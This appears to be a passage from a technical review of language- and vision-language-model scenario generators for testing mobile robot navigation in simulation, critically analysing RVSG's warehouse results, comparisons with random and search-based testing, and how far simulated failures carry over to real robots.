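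Saurabh and colleagues suggest combining the two models, for example by a vote. If a run passes only when both models accept it, the pair will miss no more failures than GPT-4.1 alone. But it will also reject every good run that GPT-4.1 rejects, and some others.

The models' uncertainty was at best weakly related to their errors, so a person could not rely on it to review only the doubtful cases. Saurabh and colleagues scored each judgment by how far it was from the truth and compared this with the model's uncertainty. For the main uncertainty measure, the rank correlation ranged from −0.02 to 0.31 depending on the model and task, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. On the task of moving objects near each other, GPT-4.1 gave its answers an average probability of 98%, even though it was wrong about most of the successes.

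The models' typical mistakes would matter for mobile robots too. They passed robot arms that almost finished the task or put a Coca-Cola can in the basket instead of a Pepsi can. When Saurabh and colleagues asked how well the arm had done a task, the models often overlooked slight collisions, hesitation and brief losses of control, and sometimes judged mainly by how the video ended. They could overlook a mobile robot's near miss with a packer at a blind corner for the same reasons, because it lasts only a second or two and the video ends with the robot safely at its destination.

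A VLM judge costs about $0.03 and takes about seven seconds per video, so judging all 750 of RVSG's runs would cost around $22. But the simulator already records where the robot and every person are at each moment, so a program can measure distances and detect collisions more reliably than a VLM can from a video. The VLM would be more useful for judging the pauses that Wu and colleagues had to replay, once a tester has compared its verdicts with people's on a sample that includes both robots waiting safely and robots that were stuck.

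## Do the generated scenarios expose navigation failures?

In RVSG's simulated warehouse, the robot hit people much more often when the vision-language model (VLM) wrote scenarios with feedback and memory. Across the five routes, it averaged 4.0 collisions per run in scenarios written for the collision requirement, compared with 1.1 in scenarios from the reduced version, which lacks both. The results for stability and efficiency are much weaker. Nobody has yet published a case in which a VLM-written scenario led engineers to a specific fault in a robot's navigation software.

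### RVSG against the reduced version

Wu and colleagues compared ten finished scenarios from each version on each route. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the reduced version and the number after it is for RVSG. The distances and collisions come from the scenarios that RVSG generated for the collision requirement. The jerk values come from those for stability, and the times from those for efficiency.

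| Route | Mean distance (m) | Collisions caused by the robot, per run | Mean jerk (m/s³) | Time to goal (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mostly open | 3.02 → 0.67 | 0.2 → 3.7 | 0.98 → 1.37 | 20.4 → 21.0 |
| 2 | 3.72 → 0.81 | 0.1 → 1.9 | 0.61 → 1.35 | 21.6 → 23.0 |
| 3, close to boxes | 1.95 → 0.39 | 0.7 → 8.0 | 0.95 → 2.24 | 21.7 → 22.1 |
| 4, close to shelves | 3.43 → 1.43 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 0.89 → 2.70 | 24.0 → 24.6 |
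| 5, straight | 3.23 → 1.50 | 3.5 → 5.3 | 1.64 → 1.22 | 31.2 → 33.2 |

The distance result is the strongest. The mean distance between the simulated people and the robot fell by 53% to 80% on all five routes.

Collisions also rose on every route, but half of the total increase comes from Route 3. Route 4 had only one more collision, 13 in ten runs instead of 12, although the mean distance there fell by two metres. The average of eight collisions per run on Route 3 could mean eight in every scenario or eighty in one, and a program that counts one long contact several times makes the second case more plausible. Wu and colleagues don't report how many of the ten scenarios contained a collision, which a tester would want to know first.

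Jerk rose on four routes and fell by a quarter on the straight one. The robot took 0.4 to 2.0 seconds (about 2% to 7%) longer to reach its goal. PAL's requirement is "a reasonable time", and an increase from 31 to 33 seconds seems unlikely to violate it.

One comparison in the table's source data does suggest that the requirement matters. The robot averaged 1.0 collisions per run when RVSG wrote scenarios for stability and 1.6 when it wrote them for efficiency, both close to the reduced version's 1.1. RVSG used the same loops and number of attempts for all three requirements, so the loops alone don't determine how many collisions occur.

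The robot's other movements changed less than you would expect from the collisions. It turned more in 14 of the 15 combinations of route and requirement, but its path usually grew by less than 2%. In the collision scenarios on Route 3, it stood still for only a quarter of a second per run. A robot that stopped for close encounters would have stood still for longer, so this robot may have kept driving while people were right beside it. That would be a weakness, but only the recordings could confirm it.

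Wu and colleagues ran no significance tests on these figures, but they later repeated some scenarios, which allows a rough check of the collision results. In the repeats of the scenarios with the strongest violations, the number of collisions had a standard deviation of 5.6. If RVSG's ten scenarios on a route vary by as much, the standard error of their mean is 5.6/√10, or about 1.8 collisions. The increase on Route 3 is about four times the standard error, which is good evidence of more collisions. The increase on Route 1 is about twice the standard error, which is suggestive. The increases on Routes 2, 4 and 5 are no larger than the standard error, so the evidence there is weak.

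### How much comes from picking the best of five?

RVSG had 50 simulated runs per route and requirement to find its ten scenarios. The reduced version almost certainly had ten runs, although Wu and colleagues don't state the number. Part of RVSG's lead may therefore come from keeping the best of five attempts.

Picking the slowest of five runs could account for RVSG's whole efficiency gain over the reduced version, which averaged 1.0 seconds. Time to goal varied between repeats of the same scenario with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.0 seconds. For normally distributed results, the largest of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the slowest run should add about 0.7 to 1.2 seconds.

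Selection alone could also explain the whole gain in jerk, without any effect from the feedback. The standard deviation of jerk between repeats was 0.9 for the scenarios with the weakest violations and 2.3 for those with the strongest. Even at the lower figure, selection would produce a gain of about 1.0, and the average gain was 0.8. This estimate is only approximate because jerk is unlikely to follow a normal distribution closely.

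Distance is different. There, the variation between repeats would account for a drop of 0.8 or 0.9 m, and the actual drop averaged 2.1 m. The remainder could come from the feedback, from the memory, from naming the requirement in the prompt, or from differences between configurations that have nothing to do with any of these. How much the last could contribute depends on how widely the reduced version's scenarios were spread around their average of 3.1 m:

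- If their mean distances were spread evenly between 0 and 6.1 m, the closest of five would average 1.0 m, which is what RVSG achieved.
- If they were spread evenly between 1.5 and 4.6 m, the closest of five would average 2.0 m, and RVSG would have done much better than selection alone.

The narrower spread seems more likely to me, because people walking around a warehouse without regard to the robot will rarely stay within a metre of it on average. But Wu and colleagues published only the averages.

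Counting how many of the 150 finished scenarios came from each round would show whether the feedback does anything beyond supplying more attempts, and it would require no new simulations. If the model learns from the results of each run, later rounds should each produce more of the finished scenarios than the first. If it doesn't, each round should produce about a fifth of them, or 30, give or take about five.

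### Replaying the harshest and mildest scenarios

For the scenarios replayed 30 times, Wu and colleagues take the tester's point of view, calling those with the strongest violations "best" and those with the weakest "worst". The terms "harshest" and "mildest" are less confusing.

To compare the two, they used a statistic by Vargha and Delaney. Take $m$ runs of the harshest scenario with results $x$, and $n$ runs of the mildest with results $y$. Pair every $x$ with every $y$, count the pairs in which $x$ is larger, and count each tie as half:

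$$\hat{A}_{12} = \frac{\#(x > y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#(x = y)}{mn}$$

Suppose the robot causes 0, 2 and 5 collisions in three runs of the harshest scenario, and 0, 0 and 1 in three runs of the mildest. Pairing each run of one scenario with each run of the other gives nine pairs. The harshest scenario has more collisions in six pairs, the same number in two and fewer in one. Each tie counts as half, so the value is (6 + 1)/9 = 0.78. A value of 0.5 means neither scenario tends to have more collisions. Wu and colleagues count an effect as medium or large if the value is at least 0.638 or at most 0.362.

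| Scenarios written for | Distance | Jerk | Time to goal | Collisions caused by the robot | Change of heading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 0.238 | 0.507 | 0.504 | 0.579 | 0.568 |
| Stability | 0.253 | 0.615 | 0.581 | 0.582 | 0.710 |
| Efficiency | 0.242 | 0.602 | 0.595 | 0.599 | 0.797 |

For distance, a low value means that people came closer to the robot in the harshest scenario. This happened in about three quarters of the pairs, whichever requirement RVSG was targeting. The difference held across repetitions and is well past the threshold. The robot also clearly turned more in the harshest scenarios for the stability and efficiency requirements.

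The collision result is statistically significant, but its effect size of 0.579 falls short of the threshold. If each run either had a collision or didn't, that value would correspond to a gap of 16 percentage points, for example collisions in 36% of runs instead of 20%, which a manufacturer would care about. The result is still disappointing because it compares the harshest scenario in each set with the mildest, where the gap should be widest. RVSG ranked the scenarios by mean distance, which turned out to be a weak predictor of how often the robot would hit someone. Even in the mildest scenarios, the number of collisions had a standard deviation of 2.7, so the robot must have hit people in some of those runs too.

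For stability and efficiency, the measures that RVSG was trying to worsen, jerk and time, also missed the threshold. The figure for time probably understates how consistently RVSG slowed the robot, though. The published p-values fit a test that pooled all five routes, with 150 runs on each side. (With 30 runs on each side, a value of 0.579 would give a p-value of about 0.3, but Wu and colleagues report one below 0.05.) Pooling hides differences in time because some routes take much longer than others. Suppose the harshest scenario added a second to every run on every route, while the routes differed from each other by several seconds. Only a fifth of the pairs would compare runs on the same route, and the harshest scenario would be slower in all of those. It would be slower in about half of the rest, giving 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, almost exactly the 0.595 in the table. The delay may therefore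 be quite consistent, though short.

Pooling also makes the evidence look broader than it is, because the 150 runs on each side are repeats of five scenarios. The runs show that these five harsh scenarios differ from these five mild ones, but they can't establish how the next scenario RVSG generates will turn out. Wu and colleagues also report no replays of the reduced version's scenarios, so the experiment doesn't test whether RVSG's lead over that version would persist in repeated runs.

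### What variation between runs means

In the replays, the harshest scenarios gave more varied results than the mildest in 18 of 21 comparisons of standard deviations. For example, the standard deviation of jerk in the stability scenarios was 2.3 for the harshest and 0.9 for the mildest, and that of collisions in the collision scenarios was 5.6 for the harshest and 2.7 for the mildest. Wu and colleagues base their main conclusion on this variability, which they take as a sign that RVSG's harshest scenarios are better at exposing unstable or unexpected behaviour.

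Some of the variation comes simply from having more encounters. If nobody comes near the robot, it causes no collisions in any of the 30 runs and the standard deviation is zero, but the count can vary once people do come near. To that extent, a larger standard deviation is just another result of people being closer.

More variation also doesn't always mean a worse robot. Pass/fail results vary most when a robot hits the packer in half of its runs and don't vary at all when it hits the packer every time, so a tester who looked for variability would prefer the scenario with the less reliable failure. Some variation is the result of good driving. If the packer arrives half a second later in one run, a sensible robot goes first in that run and waits in the others.

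It is also unclear whether the robot's behaviour varied or the simulated people's. HuNavSim's people react to the robot, so a small difference in its speed changes where they walk, which changes what the robot does next. A tester could isolate the robot's contribution by recording the people's movements in one run and replaying them in the others. Any remaining variation would come from the robot's software, its sensors and the simulator's timing.

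A scenario that only sometimes ends in a collision can be valuable. Small differences between runs can change the outcome, and comparing runs with and without a collision can show an engineer which differences matter. However, repairs take longer to confirm in such a scenario. If the robot used to hit someone in 30% of runs, the engineer would need nine collision-free runs in a row after a software update to have good evidence that the failure rate had fallen. If the rate were still 30%, the chance of nine such runs would be 0.7⁹, or about 4%.

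### The route changes the answer

On four of the five routes, the harshest collision scenario brought people significantly closer to the robot than the mildest did. On Route 5, a straight line, none of the measures differed significantly. Wu and colleagues suggest that a straight drive is too simple for the difference between scenarios to matter, and they also report that straight routes produced fewer violations.

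Their collision counts don't fit that conclusion. Without any feedback, the robot caused 3.5 collisions per run on Route 5, by far the most of any route. With RVSG, Route 5 had the second-most collisions for the collision requirement and the most for the efficiency requirement, at 5.8 per run. It is the longest route, which gives people more time to get in the way, but the count without feedback is still the highest of the five per metre. It is more likely that the harshest and mildest scenarios replayed on Route 5 were similarly bad, which a comparison between them can't distinguish from both being harmless.

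Some results reversed on other routes. Under the stability requirement, the harshest scenario on Route 1 kept people further from the robot and made it turn less than the mildest scenario, while the opposite happened on the other four routes. In the collision scenarios, jerk was significantly lower in the harshest scenario on Route 1 and higher on Route 4. Wu and colleagues think the shelves and boxes beside Route 4 leave the robot less room and force it to correct its course more often. The practitioners they consulted said realistic routes often have such tight layouts.

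RVSG multiplied collisions by eleven on Route 3 but hardly affected them on Route 4, so testing only one of these routes would have been misleading. People still choose the routes in RVSG, and their choice affected the outcome about as much as the model did.

### How far the results extend

The experiment covered one robot in one warehouse, with two simulated people. Two people can block an aisle or appear at a corner, but they can't form a queue, split into several groups or surround the robot. Wu and colleagues worked with PAL to choose requirements, routes and a building that would reflect real operations. They call for experiments with other robots.

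The results also cover only one set of ten scenarios for each route and requirement. GPT-4.1 gives different answers each time, and every scenario after the first depends on those already in the memory, so an unlucky first scenario could influence the other nine. Replaying each scenario more than 30 times would not help with this. Someone would have to run RVSG several times, starting from an empty memory each time, and compare the sets. Those runs could also use a newer model, which might read the map better or make better use of the feedback.

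The collisions may also depend on how the robot's software was configured. The tests used PAL's open-source simulation of the robot. Nav2 has many settings, such as how wide a margin to keep around obstacles, and a customer's robot may use different ones. Changing one setting might eliminate some of the collisions. That would be useful for PAL to know, but it would make the collision counts weaker evidence about the robot in general than they seem.

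### Can the scenarios tell navigation algorithms apart?

A test can be useful without a clear line between pass and fail, as long as better software does better on it. Marpally and colleagues tried this with SocRATES and three navigation algorithms:

- **MPPI**, short for model predictive path integral control, samples many possible movements a short way ahead and favours those with the lowest cost.
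- **HA-MPPI** does the same but adds a cost for entering the space around a person.
- **Nav2Can** has costs for entering that space and for passing through a group of people.

They played "Amy", an invented researcher at a delivery robot company who has to advise the developers on how people perceive the robot. They used SocRATES to make four scenarios, in which the robot had to enter a hospital lift, drive along an office corridor with people following it and blocking its way, cross an intersection where people suddenly come out of a room, and get past a group of warehouse employees. They recorded videos and had 40 people per scenario rate the robot's behaviour online, using questions from an established scale of perceived social intelligence and others on qualities such as predictability.

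No algorithm performed best in every setting. In the corridor, raters thought MPPI was more socially intelligent than Nav2Can, and one praised it for getting through at a good speed without bothering people much. In the warehouse, Nav2Can did better. One rater wrote that it went around the group, while the other two algorithms "drove right into the group of people" and could cause accidents.

Nav2Can's warehouse result is expected, since it is the only one of the three algorithms that penalises passing through groups. The result is also a good check on the scenario, because a test of behaviour around groups should favour software built for them. The corridor result is more informative because it suggests that the same caution can look worse when people are in the way on all sides. A developer who tested only one of the two scenes would have picked the wrong algorithm for the other.

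However, ratings from 40 people precisely measure opinions of the video they watched, but are little evidence of how the algorithm would behave on a second run. Marpally and colleagues mention no repeated runs. The warehouse scene, which showed the clearest difference between the algorithms, is also the one they had to repair by hand. The time saved may be the stronger argument for SocRATES. Marpally and colleagues estimate that the study took four days and would have taken about a month without it.

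A much larger experiment with physical robots and hand-designed scenarios supports the idea that rankings depend on the scene. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) ran eight configurations of navigation software through eight encounters with real people, five times each, for 320 runs. They too found trade-offs that changed from one scenario to the next. This makes SocRATES's pattern more believable, but the experiment did not test whether a model can write such scenarios as well as a person can.

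### Has a generated scenario led to a repair?

After a collision in a simulator, a manufacturer's engineers have to find out why it happened, change something and show that it no longer happens. Wu and colleagues don't name a fault in Nav2 or in PAL's settings, and they don't report changing the robot and testing it again. They do write that PAL considers RVSG an important addition to its tools and will use it for this robot and others.

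The closest published account of such work involves no VLM. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot made by ANYbotics. An evolutionary search started from five simple scenes and moved, resized and rotated the obstacles to make the robot's minimum distance from them as small as possible. RVSG uses the mean distance instead.

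In a pilot, the search produced 429 tests against an experimental algorithm, which completed 40.3% of them. The algorithm had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 m. It either drove the robot in too aggressively, so that a safety function had to stop it, or rejected gaps that were wide enough and ran out of time looking for another route. An engineer can act on a finding this specific. RVSG's published results contain nothing comparable, though its recorded positions might well reveal something similar, such as a distance at which the robot no longer reacts in time to a person stepping out.

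A newer algorithm completed 71.2% of the same 429 tests. That comparison slightly favors the newer algorithm, because the search had tailored the tests to the older one's weaknesses. But when Khatiri and colleagues generated 422 tests tailored to the newer algorithm, it still completed 68.3%, so most of the improvement was real. Wu and colleagues could run the same check by replaying RVSG's scenarios with two versions of PAL's software.

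ANYbotics then used the tool for six months. Its engineers found deficiencies in the current release's navigation software and ran the same tests on four candidates for the next release. When field tests revealed two new types of failure, the engineers asked for simulated tests that targeted them. All eight engineers in a survey rated the tool effective or very effective at finding unknown failures, although only three had used it. The failures and the results for the company's own algorithms are confidential, so even in this case outsiders cannot trace any fault from the test that exposed it to its repair. Similar confidentiality may explain why PAL has published no comparable results.

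Later work has not filled the gap. Members of the RVSG group have since studied other parts of the testing process. Saurabh and colleagues studied VLMs as judges of robot arms. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested whether three open models can warn of danger in advance. They used 34,912 labelled frames from recorded drives, including confidential PAL recordings of a TIAGo robot. Qwen was best at classifying situations as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, while InternVL often gave more useful early warnings. The paper cites RVSG as earlier work on generating scenarios, but it doesn't rerun RVSG's scenarios or try RVSG on another robot.

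Evaluations of newer scenario generators often don't measure navigation failures. In *GROVE*, Nguyen, Shcherbyna and colleagues (2026) turn a one-sentence request, such as one for a hospital queue, into behaviour trees for simulated pedestrians, and present the result as a challenge for robot navigation. They evaluated it by plotting the pedestrians' paths and having GPT-5 rate screenshots for realism and for how well they matched the request. GROVE scored higher than two older crowd generators, averaging between 5.3 and 6.6 out of 10. The paper doesn't report collisions, delays or any other results for a robot, so a developer can't tell whether these more convincing crowds are harder to drive through than the older ones. Hodge and colleagues do count failed runs for their York system, but its robot never encounters a person.

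## Do other test methods find the same failures, and do they occur on real robots?

Suppose two test methods both make the robot hit the packer at the end of the shelf. In one, a VLM sends the packer to fetch an empty box. In the other, a program shifts waypoints at random until a collision happens. If making the robot slow down near corners prevents both collisions, the two methods have found the same failure. A manufacturer that already has one method needs to know how many new failures the other would add, which a higher collision count doesn't show. The RVSG and York papers don't make this comparison, though both compare their systems with random generation. Engineers at another company have used search-based testing on an industrial robot.

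### What beating random search shows

Wu and colleagues compared RVSG with random search in a pilot, following a standard guide that recommends checking whether a problem is hard enough to need a complex algorithm. RVSG beat random search, but they published the results only in their online code repository.

Random search is unlikely to succeed on this problem. The invented warehouse in the worked example has 126 free grid points, so two people with four waypoints each could follow 126⁸, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, combinations of paths. RVSG uses only 50 simulated runs for a set of ten scenarios, and most random paths take people to places where the robot isn't. The pilot therefore shows that the model does better than chance, but it doesn't show that the task requires a VLM.

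*A search based framework for automatic generation of testing environments* found that two versions of a genetic algorithm, a search-based method, also beat random search. Wu and colleagues did not test RVSG against any such algorithm.

A fair comparison would give an evolutionary algorithm the same grid, score and 50 runs as RVSG. The algorithm might well get a better mean distance simply by having two people walk beside the robot for the whole drive. People who don't know which method produced a scenario would therefore have to judge its plausibility, and only failures in plausible scenarios would count. The comparison should also include a simple rule that sends both workers along the robot's route in the opposite direction. If RVSG does no better than this rule, its use of knowledge about warehouses adds little to the test.

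Wu and colleagues remark that feedback and memory reduced RVSG's coverage of rare but potentially critical cases, which unguided generation sometimes revealed. This suggests that different methods find different failures, although Wu and colleagues don't describe or count these cases. They propose combining guided and unguided generation.

### York's language models against random layouts

The York experiment gives random generation a larger role. Its robot, which has to visit numbered tiles in a circular arena, learned to navigate by reinforcement learning. York's loop of two language models produced 512 scenarios, as did each of two random generators. Both random generators chose between 1 and 20 tiles, but Random_1 placed 1 to 10 obstacles and Random_5 placed 5 to 10. Hodge and colleagues ran each scenario 50 times because the robot chooses its actions partly by chance, for a total of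 25,600 runs per method.

The robot completed the task in 82.0% of runs with Random_1 and 79.6% with Random_5. About half of the remaining runs timed out, and in the others the robot visited a wrong tile. In the language models' scenarios, the robot completed fewer runs, hit more obstacles and took longer routes.

The collision counts may be misleading. In the scenario with the second-lowest reward, the robot hit obstacles 144 times but still completed 43 of its 50 runs. The scenario with the third-lowest reward had only six collisions, yet the reward averaged −40.2 points per run, or about −2,000 points over all 50 runs. Each collision deducts one point, and the small penalties for each step can't total more than 150 points, so the collision penalty probably repeats for as long as the robot pushes against an obstacle, while the collision count records the obstacle only once. If so, brushing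 past ten obstacles adds more to the count than staying jammed against one for hundreds of steps.

### Harder layouts, or just more obstacles?

The language model's scenarios usually contained the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, whereas Random_1 averages 5.5 obstacles and 10.5 tiles. The language model's scenarios may be harder because they contain more obstacles and tiles, even if the arrangement is no better than chance.

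A rough calculation shows how much the number of tiles could explain. Suppose the robot has the same probability $q$ of reaching each next tile, so that it completes a scenario with $n$ tiles with probability $q^n$. To match Random_1's success rate, $q$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{n=1}^{20} q^n = 0.82$$

This gives a $q$ of about 0.981. A random generator that always placed 20 tiles would therefore lower the success rate by 14 percentage points, to $q^{20}$, or about 68%. The language model's scenarios would have to lower it clearly below 68% before any of the drop could be attributed to how they arrange the tiles.

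The same applies to collisions. The model's scenarios usually have 15 obstacles, including the five fixed ones in every scenario, compared with an average of 10.5 for Random_1. The robot also makes about twice as many trips between tiles in the model's scenarios. If collisions rise in proportion to both, the extra obstacles and trips alone would produce about 2.7 times as many collisions.

The number of tiles may also explain why the robot typically finished with a higher reward in the language model's scenarios, even though it failed more often in them. The robot earns a point for each correct tile, so a perfect run earns nearly 20 points with 20 tiles but only about 10 in the average random scenario. In the scenario with the highest reward, the robot completed all 50 runs and averaged 19.6 points, which is 20 points minus the penalty for its 1,118 steps. Hodge and colleagues, who found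 the higher rewards puzzling, suspect instead that revisions sometimes made a difficult scenario easy.

The order of the tiles has the opposite effect. The prompt told the model not to simply use numerical order, but the tiles run from 1 to 20 around the wall in at least two of the four scenarios the paper describes. The robot then only has to circle the room, whereas a random order sends it back and forth across the middle. This could also explain why the robot used its actions less evenly in the model's scenarios, since a robot that circles keeps turning the same way. Hodge and colleagues interpret the uneven use as a weakness in the robot that random scenarios miss.

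A random generator fixed at 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would settle most of this. An even more precise comparison would use the model's own 512 scenarios, with a program moving the obstacles in each one to random free positions while keeping their number, their sizes and the order of the tiles. If success rates vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, 512 scenarios per method are enough to detect a difference of about five points.

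The language model's obstacles also covered less of the arena than the random ones. The model tended to place them along eight evenly spaced directions from the centre, so it will rarely test an irregular scatter between those directions. It also built circles, T-junctions, diamonds, and lines or arcs that blocked the way. Random placement will rarely produce a closed arc. Random_5 also produced one scenario with a very low reward by chance. Hodge and colleagues recommend generating many random scenarios quickly and adding the model's scenarios to them, which fits these results.

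Some of the failures may occur because the robot trained on less crowded layouts than it was tested on. It trained with five movable obstacles of size 1, but the test scenarios have up to ten, which can be three times as large. More training on crowded layouts might remove many of the failures found by either method. Hodge and colleagues suggest adding the difficult scenarios to the training and testing again, but they haven't yet done so.

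### Search-based testing of an inspection robot

Khatiri and colleagues adapted an evolutionary search, originally a tool for testing drones, to test ANYmal, the four-legged inspection robot. In each starting scene, the robot has to walk 10 m past obstacles. The search usually changes the obstacles, but for a standard doorway, where that would make no sense, it can move the robot's starting point instead.

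For the two experimental algorithms in the pilot, Khatiri and colleagues also report success rates by starting scene:

| Starting scene | Older algorithm, tests made for it | Newer algorithm, same tests | Newer algorithm, tests made for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes side by side | 39.2% | 81.1% | 72.5% |
| Two offset boxes | 42.1% | 69.2% | 89.8% |
| Narrow corridor | 37.5% | 75.0% | 64.7% |
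| Two cylinders | 75.0% | 98.3% | 76.3% |
| L-shaped corridor | 23.1% | 48.1% | 34.8% |
| All | 40.3% | 71.2% | 68.3% |

The last two columns show whether the search finds the weaknesses of a particular algorithm or just produces scenes that are hard for any robot. Overall, the newer algorithm did 2.9 percentage points worse on tests made for it, which is within the margin of error. The overall difference is small because the algorithm did 9 to 22 points worse in four of the five scenes but 21 points better in the one with the offset boxes. The search therefore seems to adapt to the algorithm in most scenes, though not reliably. Even with the offset boxes, it found a new problem, as the robot's safety function had to stop the newer algorithm in 8.3% of the new tests and none of the old ones.

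Khatiri and colleagues did not include random search, so it's unclear how much the evolutionary algorithm contributed. The older algorithm had trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 m. The obstacles started only 2 m apart, so random changes would also have produced some gaps that narrow.

The evidence from the company's own use is stronger, though less precise. ANYbotics tests new navigation software in simulation first, then on real robots at its own facilities and at pilot customers' sites. During the six-month trial, its engineers added the search to the simulation stage. One of them said they would not release a new navigation algorithm without it. All eight engineers surveyed chose regression testing, which checks that a new version hasn't broken what worked before, as a valuable use of the search.

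The engineers also considered the simulated failures realistic. One had never seen a failure that the tool hadn't already shown, and another said its tests reflected problems that the team later met in the real world. However, the two new types of failure found in field tests of the current release had not appeared in simulation first. Khatiri and colleagues don't count how many simulated failures recurred on a real ANYmal, so the engineers' experience is the only evidence of a match. One engineer would still repeat the tests on the real robot. The doubts in the survey concerned sensor noise, moving objects and obstacles less regular in shape than boxes and cylinders.

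### What does each method need?

The three systems tested different robots on different tasks, so their failure rates can't be compared. Their demands can.

| | RVSG | Search for ANYmal | York system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs in the published experiments | 750, plus 900 repeats | At least 1,280 | 25,600 for its own scenarios |
| What people prepare | Labelled map, grid, routes and prompts | Starting scenes, permitted changes and a link to the robot's software | Descriptions of the arena, robot, requirements and task |
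| What guides the next test | Mean distance, jerk or travel time, and recorded positions | Smallest distance to an obstacle | A rule based on success, collisions and tiles visited |
| Model use | 2,550 prompts to GPT-4.1 | None | Two models on a laptop, with no fees |
| Moving people | Two | None | None |

York used many more runs than RVSG because it repeated each scenario 50 times, which its method doesn't require, while RVSG ran each configuration once. With 50 repetitions, RVSG would have needed 37,500 runs, or about ten days of simulated driving at 24 seconds per run.

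One researcher spent about 80% of his time for three months setting up the search for ANYmal. Much of that work went into connecting the test tools to ANYmal's software, and a VLM-based system would also need such a connection. The search itself needed little new code. The connection and the extensions to the two tools can now be reused for further tests of the same robot.

Search spends most of its running time on simulation, because the algorithm learns only from completed runs. An evolutionary algorithm with 50 scenarios per generation needs 1,000 runs for 20 generations. At 24 seconds per run, that is nearly seven hours for one route and one requirement. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) reduces simulation time for drones with a surrogate, a neural network that estimates how close the drone will come to an obstacle. The tester runs the full simulation only for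 the most promising scenes. If a surrogate picked the best 50 of the 1,000 warehouse scenarios, simulating them would take 20 minutes.

A surrogate would probably be less accurate for RVSG's scenarios than for a drone flying past fixed obstacles, because the packer and the robot react to each other and the distance between them depends on exactly when each reaches the corner. The tester would also have to simulate many warehouse scenarios to train the surrogate.

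The methods could also work together. Three of the eight ANYbotics engineers said turning a real failure into a starting scene for the search took a lot of effort. A VLM could draft that scene from an engineer's description, and a search algorithm could then adjust the timing and positions, which the VLM can control only roughly. The drone researchers plan a similar combination, in which a language model proposes scenarios and the surrogate quickly predicts their results.

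### Which bugs can a simulator reproduce?

Wu and colleagues did not replay any RVSG scenarios on a physical robot, and Hodge and colleagues did not replay any of theirs. Hodge's team, at York, plans to recreate its scenarios with real hardware and notes that its file format doesn't depend on the simulator. Until someone runs such tests, the best evidence on whether these failures occur on real robots comes from studies of outdoor robots.

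*Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?* (Sotiropoulos et al., 2017) examined the triggers and effects of 33 past bugs in the navigation software of Mana, an experimental robot for rough terrain. Only one bug needed a highly realistic simulation. It involved mechanical vibration, which the simulator did not reproduce. With a sample this small, the true share of such bugs in similar software could be as high as 16%.

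That result is encouraging, but it only means that a simulator could show the other bugs if someone ran the right test. The sample came from the development history, so it includes only bugs the developers had already found. Any kind of bug that both simulation and field tests tend to miss would be absent from it.

In a later experiment, Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues tested the software of Oz, a farm robot, in simulated fields and compared the results with the manufacturer's field tests. Although the simulated physics was crude, the virtual tests revealed most of the software problems found in the field, including one that had caused most of the failures. They also revealed a problem that the field tests had missed. LAAS, the French laboratory behind the Mana and Oz studies, reports in its summary *Software testing of stand-alone systems* that the manufacturer confirmed this problem.

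But the simulation also produced failures that would not happen on a real farm. This is the main risk for RVSG. Because it keeps the worst of five results, it may favour scenarios in which the simulator behaves oddly. An engineer could spend days looking for a navigation fault when the problem is how the simulated person walks.

Oz and Mana also had an advantage over a warehouse robot because their main difficulty was the ground and the objects on it, such as crops and rocks, which don't move when a robot approaches. In RVSG's tests, people's behaviour is the main source of failures and the hardest part to simulate.

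### Are the simulated people realistic enough?

The social force model behind HuNavSim keeps pedestrians from bumping into things nearby. The paper on *GROVE*, the pedestrian generator, points out that the model was not designed to guide people through a complicated building, and that simulated pedestrians behave implausibly when they have to cross a crowded scene to reach a goal. RVSG partly avoids this problem because the VLM supplies the goals and waypoints, but the force model still controls how the packer walks between waypoints and when they step aside.

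Small changes in how simulated people behave can alter the result of a test. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) makes the robot invisible to the simulated people during training, so the robot has to do all the avoiding. During testing, the people can see the robot, which is more realistic. A robot will have fewer collisions when people also try to avoid it, so a collision count means little unless the tester says which setting produced it.

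RVSG's testers could use the same switch to sort the failures they find, running each harsh scenario once with people who react to the robot and once with people who ignore it. A collision that happens in both versions doesn't depend on the details of the force model, so it's a good candidate for a test on hardware. If the robot hits only people who react, the simulated reaction may be the cause, for example because both sides swerve the same way. If it hits only people who ignore it, the robot may be relying on others to make way, which could be dangerous around a worker whose view is blocked by a box.

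Pedestrian behavior can also change which navigation software looks best. *PopNavShift* (2026) tested navigation controllers with simulated populations that behaved differently, and some rankings reversed between populations. The main pattern remained when the researchers changed the walking model or the language model behind the pedestrians, but the size of the reversals and some rankings changed. The researchers did not calibrate the populations on real people, and they represented each pedestrian as a disc, so the study does not show which ranking would hold in a particular building.

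*Challenging Human-Aware Robot Navigation with an Intelligent Human Simulation System* says tests with real people are mandatory for validating a mature system but tiresome for debugging an early one. It argues that simulation has been limited to simple scenarios because it lacks intelligent simulated people. VLMs may help by giving simulated people sensible tasks, but this doesn't make their reactions to a robot more accurate.

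### Does success in simulation carry over?

Researchers often test whether a robot that works in simulation also works in reality. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of methods based on deep reinforcement learning, found that about half of the works it covered included a physical robot. It links real-world failures to human behaviour that the simulation did not model, to noisy perception, and to people or objects hidden from the robot's sensors. All three could affect the encounter with the packer at the end of the shelf.

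Some controllers transfer well from simulation to real robots. *NavIsaacLab* (2026) trained one among simulated crowds and then used it on a real robot in a school corridor without further training. The robot followed a closed route and returned to its starting point. This supports using the simulator to train robots, but successful driving in both settings provides little evidence about whether a collision in simulation would also happen in the real corridor.

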